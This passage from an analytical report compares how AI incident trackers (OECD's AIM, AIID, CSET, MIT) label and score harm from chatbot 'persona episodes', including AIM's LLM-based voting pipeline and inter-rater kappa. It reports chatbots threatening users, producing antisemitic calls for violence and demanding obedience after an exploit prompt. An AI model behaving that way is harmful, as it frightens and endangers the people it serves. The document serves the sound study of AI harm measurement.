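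An event that passes the test becomes an AIID incident, whereas the OECD would call the same event a hazard. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general division between definitions that require actual harm and definitions that include potential harm. The difference can affect which events a study includes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a procedure for combining records from AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, another public repository. For AIM events that no human-edited record covered, the procedure kept only those with reported actual harm. Hazards and near misses that only AIM had recorded would therefore be missing from the study.

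### AIID's "issue"

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a separate category, called an AI issue, for concerns that fall short of near harm. Atherton and McGregor define an AI issue as a reported danger from an AI system where the harm or near harm has not happened yet, or nobody has noticed it. The category covers hazards, vulnerabilities and recurring concerns that have no qualifying event. AIID proposed this second tier after its editors had worked through more than 2,000 incident reports, and compared it with similar arrangements in aviation and computer security.

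A paper showing that a kind of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue. A wrong chatbot answer that no one relies on is usually an issue too, though the guide also allows editors to treat it as a mere product error and leave it unrecorded.

All three routes from a persona episode to harm would begin as issues. Each would become an incident once something concrete happened, such as psychological injury to a vulnerable user, repeated harmful interaction with one person, or an unauthorised action by a system with tools.

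When editors classify an episode as an issue, they keep it as a source report and do not give it an incident record. The MIT tracker scores AIID incidents, so the episode will probably never receive a severity score.

### CSET's "harm issue"

CSET's terms are easy to confuse with AIID's, but CSET counts near misses as a kind of issue, whereas AIID counts them as incidents. Hoffmann and Frase define a harm event as an episode in which harm definitely occurred, and a harm issue as one in which harm did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the potential for harm was imminent. In CSET's taxonomy for AIID, this means that harm would have occurred if not for randomness, luck or an atypical intervention.

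Hoffmann and Frase illustrate all three terms with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is not a near miss, but it is still a harm issue because the same failure could plausibly injure someone on another day.

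In terms of self-harm, the message to Vidhay Reddy looks most like the empty junction. He said it frightened him, but he did not describe coming close to hurting himself. Hoffmann and Frase do not call the junction case a near miss, even though it was luck that nobody was crossing the road. The same reasoning seems to apply to the luck that the message reached him and not somebody in crisis.

CSET's taxonomy for AIID does not distinguish between events and issues for intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the distinction is less clear for this kind of harm, and that AIID's reports often lack the detail needed to make it. A persona episode can therefore be a CSET harm issue only if it might have led to tangible harm, such as self-injury or financial loss. The taxonomy does not record psychological harm, so the possibility that a message could terrify someone does not count.

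CSET's earlier annotations suggest that the line is hard to draw. Its first taxonomy included a field for whether an incident had caused harm or was a near miss. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators marked 41 incidents "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown". Carelessness probably does not explain the 44, because two annotators classified each incident independently and colleagues reviewed the results. Some press reports may have contained too little detail. The field also had no option for a case like the empty junction, where nobody was hurt or nearly hurt. The published counts do not show how many incidents were unclear for each reason. They also cover all kinds of AI system, so they are not an estimate of how often persona episodes are near misses.

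CSET applied its later taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The message to Reddy, Grok's posts and Gemini's loops all came after that, so CSET did not classify them with it.

### A threat that the user ignores

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to proofread a letter. Over several turns its replies become irritable, and then it writes that it knows where he lives and will publish his address unless he sends it money. He assumes this is a glitch and closes the window. He is never frightened and loses nothing, but he later sends a screenshot to a newspaper.

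Under the OECD definitions, this episode is not an incident because it caused none of the harms they list. It could reasonably be classed as a hazard, since the same threat could seriously frighten another user or persuade them to pay. Classing it as a serious hazard would require evidence that such threats lead to serious harm, or that the chatbot could publish addresses.

An AIID editor would have to decide whether the man's indifference was an external factor that prevented harm. He is independent of the chatbot, as the worker who cuts the power is independent of the robot. But the worker interrupts a dangerous sequence already under way, while the man's indifference means that none begins. His case is closer to the wrong answer that no one relies on, so the threat counts as an issue.

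A CSET annotator could find possible tangible harm in the demand for money. If there was a reasonable probability that a user would pay, the threat is a harm issue. It is not a near miss, because this man was never close to paying. The annotator might instead record the threat as detrimental content, which would count as intangible harm even though the man ignored it, because CSET does not separate actual from potential intangible harm.

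Small changes to the story alter the labels, as the following applications of the published wording show.

| What happens | Perset and Aranda | Atherton and McGregor | Hoffmann and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man reads the threat and ignores it | Hazard | Issue | Harm issue, if payment was reasonably probable |
| The operator's filter deletes the threat before he sees it | Hazard, if the filter could plausibly fail | Issue at most | Harm issue at most, unless the filter caught it by luck |
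| He starts to pay and a bank clerk stops him | Hazard, as a near miss; incident if his fear harmed his health | Incident, as near harm | Near miss |

### Can an episode be a minor incident and a serious hazard?

The message to Reddy probably counts as a minor incident because it frightened him. It also seems to fit the definition of a serious hazard if the same words could plausibly contribute to a suicide. It can be both only if the OECD's categories can overlap.

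There is some reason to think that incidents and hazards are mutually exclusive. Perset and Aranda contrast the terms, using "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Their table of the dimensions of harm lists a hazard as an example of harm that has not materialised. It also includes a severity scale that runs from hazard through incident and serious incident to catastrophe, and an event would normally occupy only one place on such a scale. Overlap between the categories would also lead to double counting. Almost any incident could happen again, so if incidents could also be hazards, nearly all of them would be, and adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

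The wording of the definitions supports the opposite view, that an incident can also be a hazard. The definition of a hazard does not require that no harm has occurred, and an event that has done a small harm can still plausibly lead to a larger one. The scale of severity is weak evidence against this, since Perset and Aranda present it as one of several illustrative ways to classify harm. Double counting is a reason to be careful with totals, but it does not justify leaving out a fact about the event. Although nearly every incident may also be an ordinary hazard, far fewer are serious hazards, so the additional label would still be informative.

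The case for allowing both labels is stronger, especially if the hazard is the chatbot's disposition. Gemini's message to Reddy would then be the incident, and Gemini's tendency to write such messages, if it has one, would be the serious hazard. These are different things, so using both labels is not contradictory. CSET's definitions lead to a similar result because Hoffmann and Frase define harm events and harm issues by what a particular person or group experienced. A message could therefore be a harm event for the person it injured and a harm issue for other users who might receive it.

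Record-keepers often require a choice anyway. On AIID's submission form, a report is either an "incident" or an "issue", and "issue" is reserved for sources without a qualifying event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AIM gives each event a single label. Once the message to Reddy is labelled an "incident", neither record has a second label to show that the next recipient could be in greater danger.

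## How the OECD's reporting form and news monitor assign a label

The OECD's reporting form has room for a second label. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an AI failure, so that different countries can collect reports in the same format. AIM, the OECD's news monitor, uses much of the same vocabulary but gives each event one label, which depends on how journalists covered it.

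### The reporting form

Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four sources: AIM, the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied missing details.

Seven of the form's 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and harm type. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional, though organisations that adopt the form can make more fields mandatory.

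The severity field has options for hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, plus a space for anything else. It also records status, because the choice between "hazard" and "incident" depends on whether harm occurred. The word "serious" describes how bad the actual or possible harm is.

The options are not strictly ordered by severity. A chatbot that could plausibly drive people to suicide is a serious hazard. Keeping one man awake for a night may count as an incident, which comes later in the list, but few people would consider it worse.

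Perset and colleagues make severity a "multi-selection" field, so a submitter can pick one or several options. A submitter could therefore label Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy both an incident and a serious hazard. This may be unintentional, since most fields with a fixed list of answers also allow several answers. But the form restricts two fields, the breadth of deployment and the system's level of autonomy, to a single choice, so its designers could have done the same for severity.

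Harm type is a separate field, with options that include physical, psychological, reputational, economic and environmental harm, and harm to human rights and the public interest. These options suit persona episodes better than the four classes of harm in the OECD's definition of an incident, which do not list psychological or reputational harm separately. A frightened user can select "psychological" but must still decide whether the fright was bad enough to make the event an incident.

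If Reddy had filled in the form himself, he could have identified himself as a user of the system, attached the conversation and named Gemini as the direct cause, an option that covers malfunctions and erroneous output. For Tay, a submitter would probably add "intentional misuse", because Twitter users baited it. For Grok, "human error" might fit, since that category includes developers' mistakes and xAI blamed a software update.

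Reddy would have had more trouble supporting the label "serious hazard". The most useful evidence would be the steps to reproduce the message and an explanation of how the model or its training data contributed to it. The form's fields for this evidence are optional, and an ordinary user could rarely complete the technical ones. Google could complete them, but the form does not require it to submit anything.

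Perset and colleagues expected AIM to accept reports from the public in this format. According to the OECD's account of the monitor's methods, that submission process is still in development, so AIM continues to rely on the news.

### From news stories to a label

The OECD's published description of AIM's method did not change between September 2025 and December 2026. The pipeline runs daily and has five steps:

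1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
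3. The same models classify each article from its own text. The event then takes the most common label among its articles, even if this overrides the label from the previous step. If no article qualifies as an incident or a hazard, the event becomes "unrelated".
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as harm type and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the pipeline selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
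5. The pipeline finds the ten existing records whose summaries are most similar to the new one. If o3-mini judges that the new event belongs with any of them, it groups them together. Otherwise AIM creates a new record.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage, and warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event. This seems to have happened with Grok. One AIM record covers Grok's antisemitic posts of early July 2025 and draws on articles from 6 to 9 July. A second record, the OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025), also concerns antisemitic messages and draws on coverage from 17 July. Anyone who counts AIM records to see how often chatbots misbehave could therefore count one episode twice.

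The time limit also affects what a record contains. AIM currently generates the summary and other details when it adds the event, so they may omit anything that emerges later, such as a company's explanation or a user's account of lasting distress.

The published description also omits some of the labels now in use. The models' explanations often label an article "Complementary Information" if it provides background or reports a reaction without describing new harm. The label "Beneficial Use" also appears in explanations from late November 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). The OECD has not explained how articles with these labels count when AIM determines the most common label.

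### Three articles about one message

Suppose a chatbot tells a student to die, and three newspapers cover it. The first article interviews the student, who was frightened for a day. The second asks a psychologist how the message might have affected a suicidal teenager. The third quotes a politician who wants new rules to prevent a death. The models label the first article an incident because it describes psychological harm, and the other two hazards because they describe harm that might happen. The event takes the majority label, so it is classified as a hazard.

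If the third newspaper had reprinted the first one's interview, the event would have been labelled an incident. The chatbot's message and the student's fright would have been the same either way, so the label depends on which part of the story the journalists emphasised.

Majority voting is a poor way to decide whether harm occurred. An event is an incident if it harmed anyone, so one reliable report of harm is enough. An article that doesn't mention the student's fright is not evidence that he was calm, but AIM still counts it against the incident label.

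More coverage can make this worse. Suppose each article has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning the fright, independently of the others, and that the models label articles that mention it as incidents and the rest as hazards. With three articles, the probability that at least one mentions the fright is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. The incident label requires a majority, in this case at least two articles, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35 per cent. With 15 articles, at least one almost certainly mentions the fright, but the probability that a majority do falls to about 21 per cent.

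If one newspaper invents an injury, or a model misreads one article, the majority vote can keep that mistake from deciding the label. This is useful when articles contradict each other, but here they cover different parts of the story. AIM could handle both cases better by checking whether any article reports a specific harm from a credible source, and applying the majority rule only if another article disputes that report.

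### The vote on Grok

Something similar to the invented example happened on a small scale in the OECD's record of Grok's posts from early July 2025. Of the first 31 articles listed, the models labelled 23 as incidents, seven as complementary information and one as a hazard. The hazard was a NewsBytes article about Grok's bias against Democrats. According to the model's explanation, the article described biased statements but no specific case in which they had caused harm. Other articles on the same controversy put more weight on the antisemitism and were labelled incidents.

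The votes were not independent, because news outlets copy one another. Five of the 31 articles have the same headline, which came from TechCrunch. The models labelled four of them as incidents and labelled the fifth, on a personal blog, as complementary information. A widely reprinted story can therefore influence the label more than a careful investigation published in one newspaper.

The models also gave very similar stories different labels. Five articles had headlines about Grok blaming Donald Trump or Elon Musk for deaths in the Texas floods. The models labelled four of them complementary information because Grok had not caused the deaths. They labelled the other an incident because, according to the explanation, Grok's answers had spread misinformation and so harmed communities. The record also includes an article about Grok misidentifying a clip from a *Hunger Games* film, which the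 models labelled an incident because of misinformation.

None of these oddities affected the final label, because the incident label led by a wide margin. They could easily matter for an episode with little coverage, such as the message to Reddy. If AIM had two articles about an event and the models labelled one an incident and the other a hazard, the labels would be tied, and the OECD's description includes no rule for breaking ties.

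### What automation gains

The pipeline's main advantage is scale, since human editors would struggle to read as much news, especially in as many languages. The second Grok record, for example, draws on a Serbian news site. The OECD estimates that AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps around 10 as incidents or hazards, though it gives an average of 30 elsewhere in the same description. By late November 2026, the monitor held about 19,438 incidents and hazards.

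The pipeline also applies the same definitions and procedure to every event, whereas human editors may vary in strictness or get tired. It publishes a written reason for each label, so outsiders can find mistakes like the ones in the Grok record. But the same procedure can still produce inconsistent results, as it did with the articles about the Texas floods.

Researchers can use a collection this large to track changes in media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health. It finds that some themes are getting a growing share of coverage, some are getting a shrinking share, and others get attention only intermittently. A theme's share can shrink even while the number of reports about it grows.

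According to the figures in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, about 63 per cent of AIM's records were incidents and the rest were hazards. Some of the records labelled hazards may describe events like the frightened student's, in which harm occurred but most articles focused on what might have happened.

### How little harm is enough

AIM can also make the opposite mistake and label an event an incident when it caused hardly any harm. In August 2026, a bug made Grok send users gibberish. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) attributes harm to users to confusion and disruption of service, and lists that harm as psychological. Under AIID's guide, this would almost certainly count as ordinary friction.

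The reasoning in the OECD's record of Bing revealing its confidential instructions in February 2023 is weaker still. The explanation mentions frustrated users, misinformation that "could lead to harm" and a potential loss of trust in AI. Most of this is possible harm, which would normally make the event a hazard, but AIM labelled it an incident. The record lists the harm type as reputational and the affected party as business, so the harm was probably embarrassment to Microsoft.

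A February 2024 episode involving Copilot, Microsoft's successor to the Bing chatbot, is a better case for the incident label. Users found a prompt that made Copilot adopt a godlike persona, demand obedience and threaten them. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), some people who received such messages had post-traumatic stress disorder. The explanation cites psychological or emotional distress, which is at least a plausible harm to health. The episode counts even though users provoked the behaviour, because the OECD's definition includes misuse.

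All three records have the status "incident", so in AIM the word can mean anything from a confusing reply to threats against vulnerable people. Harm type does not separate the records well either, since the Copilot and gibberish records both include "psychological". A harm type also does not show that anyone was harmed, because AIM assigns harm types to hazards too. One hazard in the OECD's listing, about American military vehicles still in development, has the harm type "Physical (death)" although nobody had died.

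### The severity field

AIM's severity field should distinguish trivial events from grave ones. In a summary of the monitor's contents, Perset and colleagues described the field as "mostly related to physical harm", with values including hazard, injury and death. On that description, the field would have been of little use for persona episodes, which rarely injure anyone, but it could at least have separated an injury from a death.

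Recent records no longer fit the description, because they use "AI incident" as a severity value, even for events with no physical harm. One example is the OECD's *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026), which covers an investigation into how Google's AI search tools responded to children on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. The record lists only psychological harm.

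The new value also covers deaths. The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025) concerns a murder-suicide that occurred after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a man's paranoid delusions. The following AIM records all have the status "incident".

| Event | Date of record | Harm types | Severity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing reveals its instructions | February 2023 | Reputational | None shown |
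| Copilot threatens users | February 2024 | Psychological, reputational | None shown |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 2025 | Rights, psychological, reputational, public interest | AI incident |
| ChatGPT and two deaths | August 2025 | Physical (death), psychological | AI incident |
| Google's search tools and children | July 2026 | Psychological | AI incident |
| Grok's gibberish | August 2026 | Psychological | None shown |

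When the severity field is filled in for these records, it only repeats the event's status. The two deaths have the same severity as Grok's posts, although the OECD defines an event that leads to a death as a serious AI incident. Six records are too few to show how AIM fills in the field across its collection, and some records may use "serious" correctly. But a researcher who filtered for "AI incident" would get these deaths and Grok's posts together.

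An optional field on the reporting form would do this better. Submitters can enter the number of deaths, injuries and people affected, and any economic losses. For most persona episodes, though, the only figure available would be the number of people affected, which does not measure how badly the chatbot frightened or offended each of them.

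## What severity scales measure and how consistently they are applied

AIM's severity field mostly repeats an event's status, so it barely distinguishes a frightening message from a death. CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative have both tried to grade harm in more detail. CSET's annotators graded 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand, while the initiative uses language models. Both scales have five levels, but they define them differently, and a user's fright is hard to place on either.

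### CSET's first scale

Annotators using CSET's first taxonomy, created in 2021, gave each incident a single overall severity level. The AI Incident Database publishes the definitions and the number of incidents at each level.

| Level | Harm | Includes harm that nearly occurred? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | No | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | Yes | 19 |
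| Moderate | People injured but not killed, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties | Yes | 12 |
| Severe | A small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption of such interests on at least a regional or national scale | Yes | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or serious disruption on a national or global scale | Yes | None listed |
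| Unclear/unknown | No level assigned | – | 16 |

The counts add up to 99. AIID shows at most five values for each field, so the remaining incident could be Critical, or the annotators could have left the field blank. Of the 83 incidents with a listed level, 65 (78 per cent) are Negligible or Minor.

Every level from Minor upwards covers both harm that occurred and harm that nearly occurred, so the scale combines actual harm with part of potential severity. A "Severe" rating can mean that somebody died or that somebody almost did. For example, a near miss in which a falling roof tile could have fractured a passer-by's skull would be rated Severe.

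Near misses are worth recording because a car that almost kills a pedestrian may need repairing as urgently as one that does. However, a reader who sees only the severity level cannot tell whether the harm happened or nearly happened. Researchers could try to separate the two using the taxonomy's near-miss field, but annotators marked 44 incidents "unclear" there.

The wording on near harm is little help in classifying persona episodes, because no published account suggests that Sydney's threats or Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy brought anyone close to injury.

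A bigger problem for these episodes is that the definition of Minor mentions property, society, politics and civil liberties, but not people. Harm to a person must be either an inconvenience, which is Negligible, or an injury, which is Moderate. Annotators who regard a day of fear as an inconvenience would therefore rate Reddy's case two levels lower than those who regard it as an injury. Minor, the level in between, has the most suitable name, but its definition does not cover harm to a person.

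Annotators could record psychological harm under this taxonomy, but they had no wording for grading its severity. This problem came up often, since they recorded psychological harm, caused or nearly caused, in 18 incidents, one fewer than the most common type, harm to social or political systems.

Clear wording did not guarantee consistent scores either. The annotators recorded a death in eight incidents but rated only six incidents Severe and at most one Critical. At least one fatal incident therefore got a lower level, "unclear" or no level, perhaps because the annotators doubted that the AI system had caused the death. As a result, the severity levels cannot be used to count fatal incidents.

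### Counting harm without grading it

CSET's second taxonomy has no severity scale. Hoffmann and Frase left both the severity of a harm and how widely it spreads to future work. They wrote that research on how to measure both was continuing, and that intangible harm was a particular concern.

Annotators recorded whether tangible harm had happened, had been imminent or might happen later, and counted deaths and injuries. A lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury under the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. For intangible harm, annotators mainly recorded whether a harm of special interest to CSET was present.

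This approach avoids disputes over whether an injury is Moderate or Severe, and a death count is more informative than a label. But persona episodes usually involve no deaths or injuries, which leaves only the answer on intangible harm. In the AI Incident Database's *TayBot* entry, that answer is "yes", with a note citing racist and misogynist tweets, far-right ideology and attacks on certain religions. A single insulting reply could also get a "yes", because the instructions list insults and threats of violence as detrimental content.

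Sydney's threats therefore fit into CSET's taxonomy more easily than Hoffmann and Frase's shorter description suggests. Whether the message to Reddy fits is less certain, because for intangible harm annotators also consider whether a definable class of people was harmed, such as "Twitter users", and Reddy was one student.

### The MIT tracker's scale

The MIT tracker combines categories from CSET's second taxonomy with a new severity scale. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described the tool he had developed and listed its ten original categories:

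- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage;
- toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and infringement of privacy.

The tracker's earlier categories did not include psychological harm. A user's fright could affect the scores only indirectly, for example if the model treated the message that caused it as toxic content. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker now has 13 categories. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or to their ability to find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

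Each category has five severity levels. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* numbers them from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") and describes the scale as adding "quantifiable criteria" to CSET's work. Such criteria are easy to imagine for deaths or lost money, but neither version's text explains what separates a 2 from a 3 for psychological harm or toxic content.

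A severity scale could measure psychological harm by how long the distress lasted, whether the person needed treatment, or how many people suffered it, and the choice affects how episodes rank. For example, a message that mildly upsets a million people would rank above one that causes a single breakdown if the scale gave most weight to the number of people, but below it if the scale gave most weight to the need for treatment.

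The lowest level is also ambiguous because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A 1 for psychological harm can mean that a user was slightly upset, that the user was fine, or that journalists didn't ask how the user was affected. An incident in which a robot damages a fence will normally also get a 1 for psychological harm.

Ambiguity at the bottom of the scale also makes trends harder to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that toxic content became more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. The content may have become worse. But if the ratings included incidents with no toxic content, another possibility is that toxic content appeared in more of the recorded incidents, even if each was no worse than before. This second explanation is at least plausible because chatbots became much more common over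 the same period.

Mylius also warned that the levels are not equivalent across categories, so a 3 for privacy is not meant to be as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Yet the tracker's incident table, published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, includes a preset search that selects incidents by their highest score in any category and lists the highest scores first, treating equal scores as equally severe whatever the kind of harm.

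### Scoring without the reports' commentary

Mylius's tool scored an incident with two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In the first, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, listed the reported harms by category, and labelled the kind of risk and its cause. In the second, it rated the severity of each listed harm.

The second request contained only structured information about the harms. Mylius left out the reports' commentary because he had found that it contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so people could investigate mistakes.

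One headline about Sydney, listed in the AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users*, compares Bing to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. A model that gave weight to such comparisons when scoring severity could easily score a few nasty messages too high.

But commentary can contain useful warnings. A psychologist's opinion about what a message like Reddy's might do to someone else would probably not reach the severity step. Leaving it out is reasonable if severity means how bad the harm was. Other scales are designed to rate potential severity.

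Because the model reads the reports and assigns the scores in separate steps, it cannot correct an omission from the first step during the second. Persona episodes are vulnerable to this because the harm is often mentioned in a single sentence of a long article, such as Roose's remark that he had trouble sleeping. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* states that the scores cover reported harm, both direct and indirect, so the lost sleep should count if the model notices it.

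### Sydney and Grok on both scales

The table below gives the author's own severity scores for two contrasting episodes. AIID's entries for them show no severity score, and the OECD monitor lists Grok's severity only as "AI incident". The MIT descriptions don't define the middle levels, so the table uses 2 for slight or brief harm to a few people and 3 for clear harm to a large group without lasting injury.

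| Scale or category | Sydney | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's first scale | Negligible, or Moderate if fright is an injury | Minor, or Moderate if the effect on society was material |
| MIT: toxic or malicious content | 2 | 3 |
| MIT: psychological harm | 2 | 2 |
| MIT: differential treatment | 1 | 2 |
| MIT: the other ten categories | 1 | 1 |

Sydney's messages were hostile, but they appeared in private conversations with a limited group of testers. The chatbot threatened Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar, and Lazar posted a recording of it threatening him and then deleting its message. Roose had trouble sleeping. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) reported that Bing's launch had led to fear and uncertainty among users. Together, these facts justify a score of 2 for psychological harm, but not clearly a 3.

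Mollman also reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. Including those users would increase the number of people affected, but there is no evidence that it would increase the severity of the worst individual harm. Whether the score should rise depends on how much weight the number of people gets, which is not specified in the published descriptions.

Grok's posts were public and aimed at a group. According to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*, Grok attacked users with traditionally Jewish surnames and called for people with "certain surnames" to be rounded up and eliminated. The table gives the posts a 3 for toxic content because the reports describe no violence afterward. A 4 could also be defended, since few messages are worse than a call for genocide.

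The score of 2 for Grok's psychological harm is less well supported. Many Jewish readers were probably frightened, but the coverage focuses far more on what Grok wrote than on how individual readers felt. The evidence for Sydney is better here because one of its users wrote a long article about the experience.

The ratings on CSET's scale depend heavily on whether fright counts as being "injured". Grok rates one level above Sydney if it doesn't, but if it does, Sydney rises to Moderate and Grok is almost certainly Moderate too.

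In the MIT data, the AIID entries for the two episodes have the same risk category and the same labels for main cause, timing and intent, so only a severity score could distinguish them.

The cause of the episode does not affect that score. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated Grok's instructions shortly beforehand, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. A developer would want to know whether this instruction produced the posts, but they harmed readers equally whether they came from an instruction, a fault in training or a random error.

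### How closely two experts agreed

Expert reviewers also have difficulty assigning severity scores like those above. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID reports on ten incidents. They worked independently, followed the same instructions as the language models and used no outside knowledge. Each reviewer rated the severity of every incident for ten types of harm, which produced 100 pairs of ratings.

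The report does not name the ten types, but the original scale had ten categories and psychological harm was added later, so the reviewers probably did not rate it. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about how consistently people can score a user's fright.

The initiative chose one incident from each of its seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. So only two of the ten incidents came from "discrimination and toxicity", the domain that includes the Sydney, Tay and Grok episodes, and neither necessarily involved a chatbot.

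The reviewers' agreement on severity, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.31. Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", which is two bands below "substantial".

The formula compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

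Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first rater scored i and the second rater scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each rater had assigned the same mix of scores at random, which is the first rater's frequency of i multiplied by the second rater's frequency of j. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

A kappa of 0.31 therefore means that the reviewers' weighted disagreement was 69 per cent of the amount expected by chance. This is weaker agreement than one might hope for from two experts with identical instructions.

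Combining all ten harm types may overstate how well the reviewers agree. If both know that AI incidents rarely damage the environment but often involve toxic content, they will score the environment low and toxic content higher. Their agreement will then beat chance even if they differ on which of two toxic incidents was worse. The 100 ratings also come from only ten incidents, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent ratings would.

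In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it. They attributed part of the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. Inconsistent ratings therefore do not prove that the reviewers were careless.

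### When nearly every score is 1

Raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. For example, two raters might score 100 incidents and both give a 1 to 90 of them. In five of the others, the first rater gives a 1 and the second a 2, and in the remaining five the scores are reversed. They give the same score 90 per cent of the time and never differ by more than a point.

The weighted disagreement is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Each rater scored 95 cases as 1 and five as 2, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05, which means agreement was slightly worse than chance.

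Each rater gave five incidents a severity score of 2, but the raters did not agree on any of them. They agreed that most incidents were trivial but did not consistently identify which ones were not.

Small changes to the example alter kappa dramatically while exact agreement stays at 90 per cent.

| Pairs on which the raters agree | Pairs on which they disagree | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
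| 90 at 1-1 | Five at 1-2, five at 2-1 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 45 at 1-1, 45 at 2-2 | Five at 1-2, five at 2-1 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 89 at 1-1, one at 5-5 | Five at 1-2, five at 2-1 | 90% | 0.75 |

The last row matters most for persona episodes. Replacing one trivial incident with a catastrophe that both raters recognise raises kappa from −0.05 to 0.75, but the raters are no better at telling a 1 from a 2. A tracker's raters could therefore achieve a high kappa by recognising deaths while scoring incidents with frightened users almost at random.

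If two raters agree on 90 incidents and differ by one point on the rest, their scores are good enough for many purposes, such as estimating what share of incidents caused no serious harm. Exact agreement is a better measure than kappa for that purpose. But these raters cannot reliably tell which of two minor episodes was worse.

Most of the MIT scores are probably at the low end of the scale, because most incidents cause only a few of the ten types of harm and every type with no reported harm gets a 1. The initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that only one incident had scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. Nearly all the environmental ratings in the pilot were therefore probably 1s, and several other categories may have been similar. This could explain part of the low kappa, and it would mean that much of the agreement was about harm that was obviously absent.

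### How the language models compared

After rating the incidents separately, the two reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on a score for each rating. The initiative then compared ratings from eight language models with the agreed scores. The eight were Sonnet 4, the model in use at the time, and seven possible replacements.

Without any changes to the models' instructions, several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement most clearly. The initiative considered Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 the strongest overall because they matched or exceeded Sonnet 4 on nearly all of the study's five classifications, which were the incident's severity, cause, domain, subdomain and risk level under the EU's AI Act.

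The tracker's website now states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. For severity, agreement between experts is only "fair".

The comparison also favours the models. A consensus is usually easier to match than one person's opinion, since discussion removes some individual mistakes. Suppose two reviewers differ on ten ratings out of 100 and settle five in each one's favour. Each reviewer matches the consensus on 95 ratings but the other reviewer on only 90. A model that matched the consensus on 92 would score above the reviewers' 90 with each other, but below the 95 that each of them scored against the consensus.

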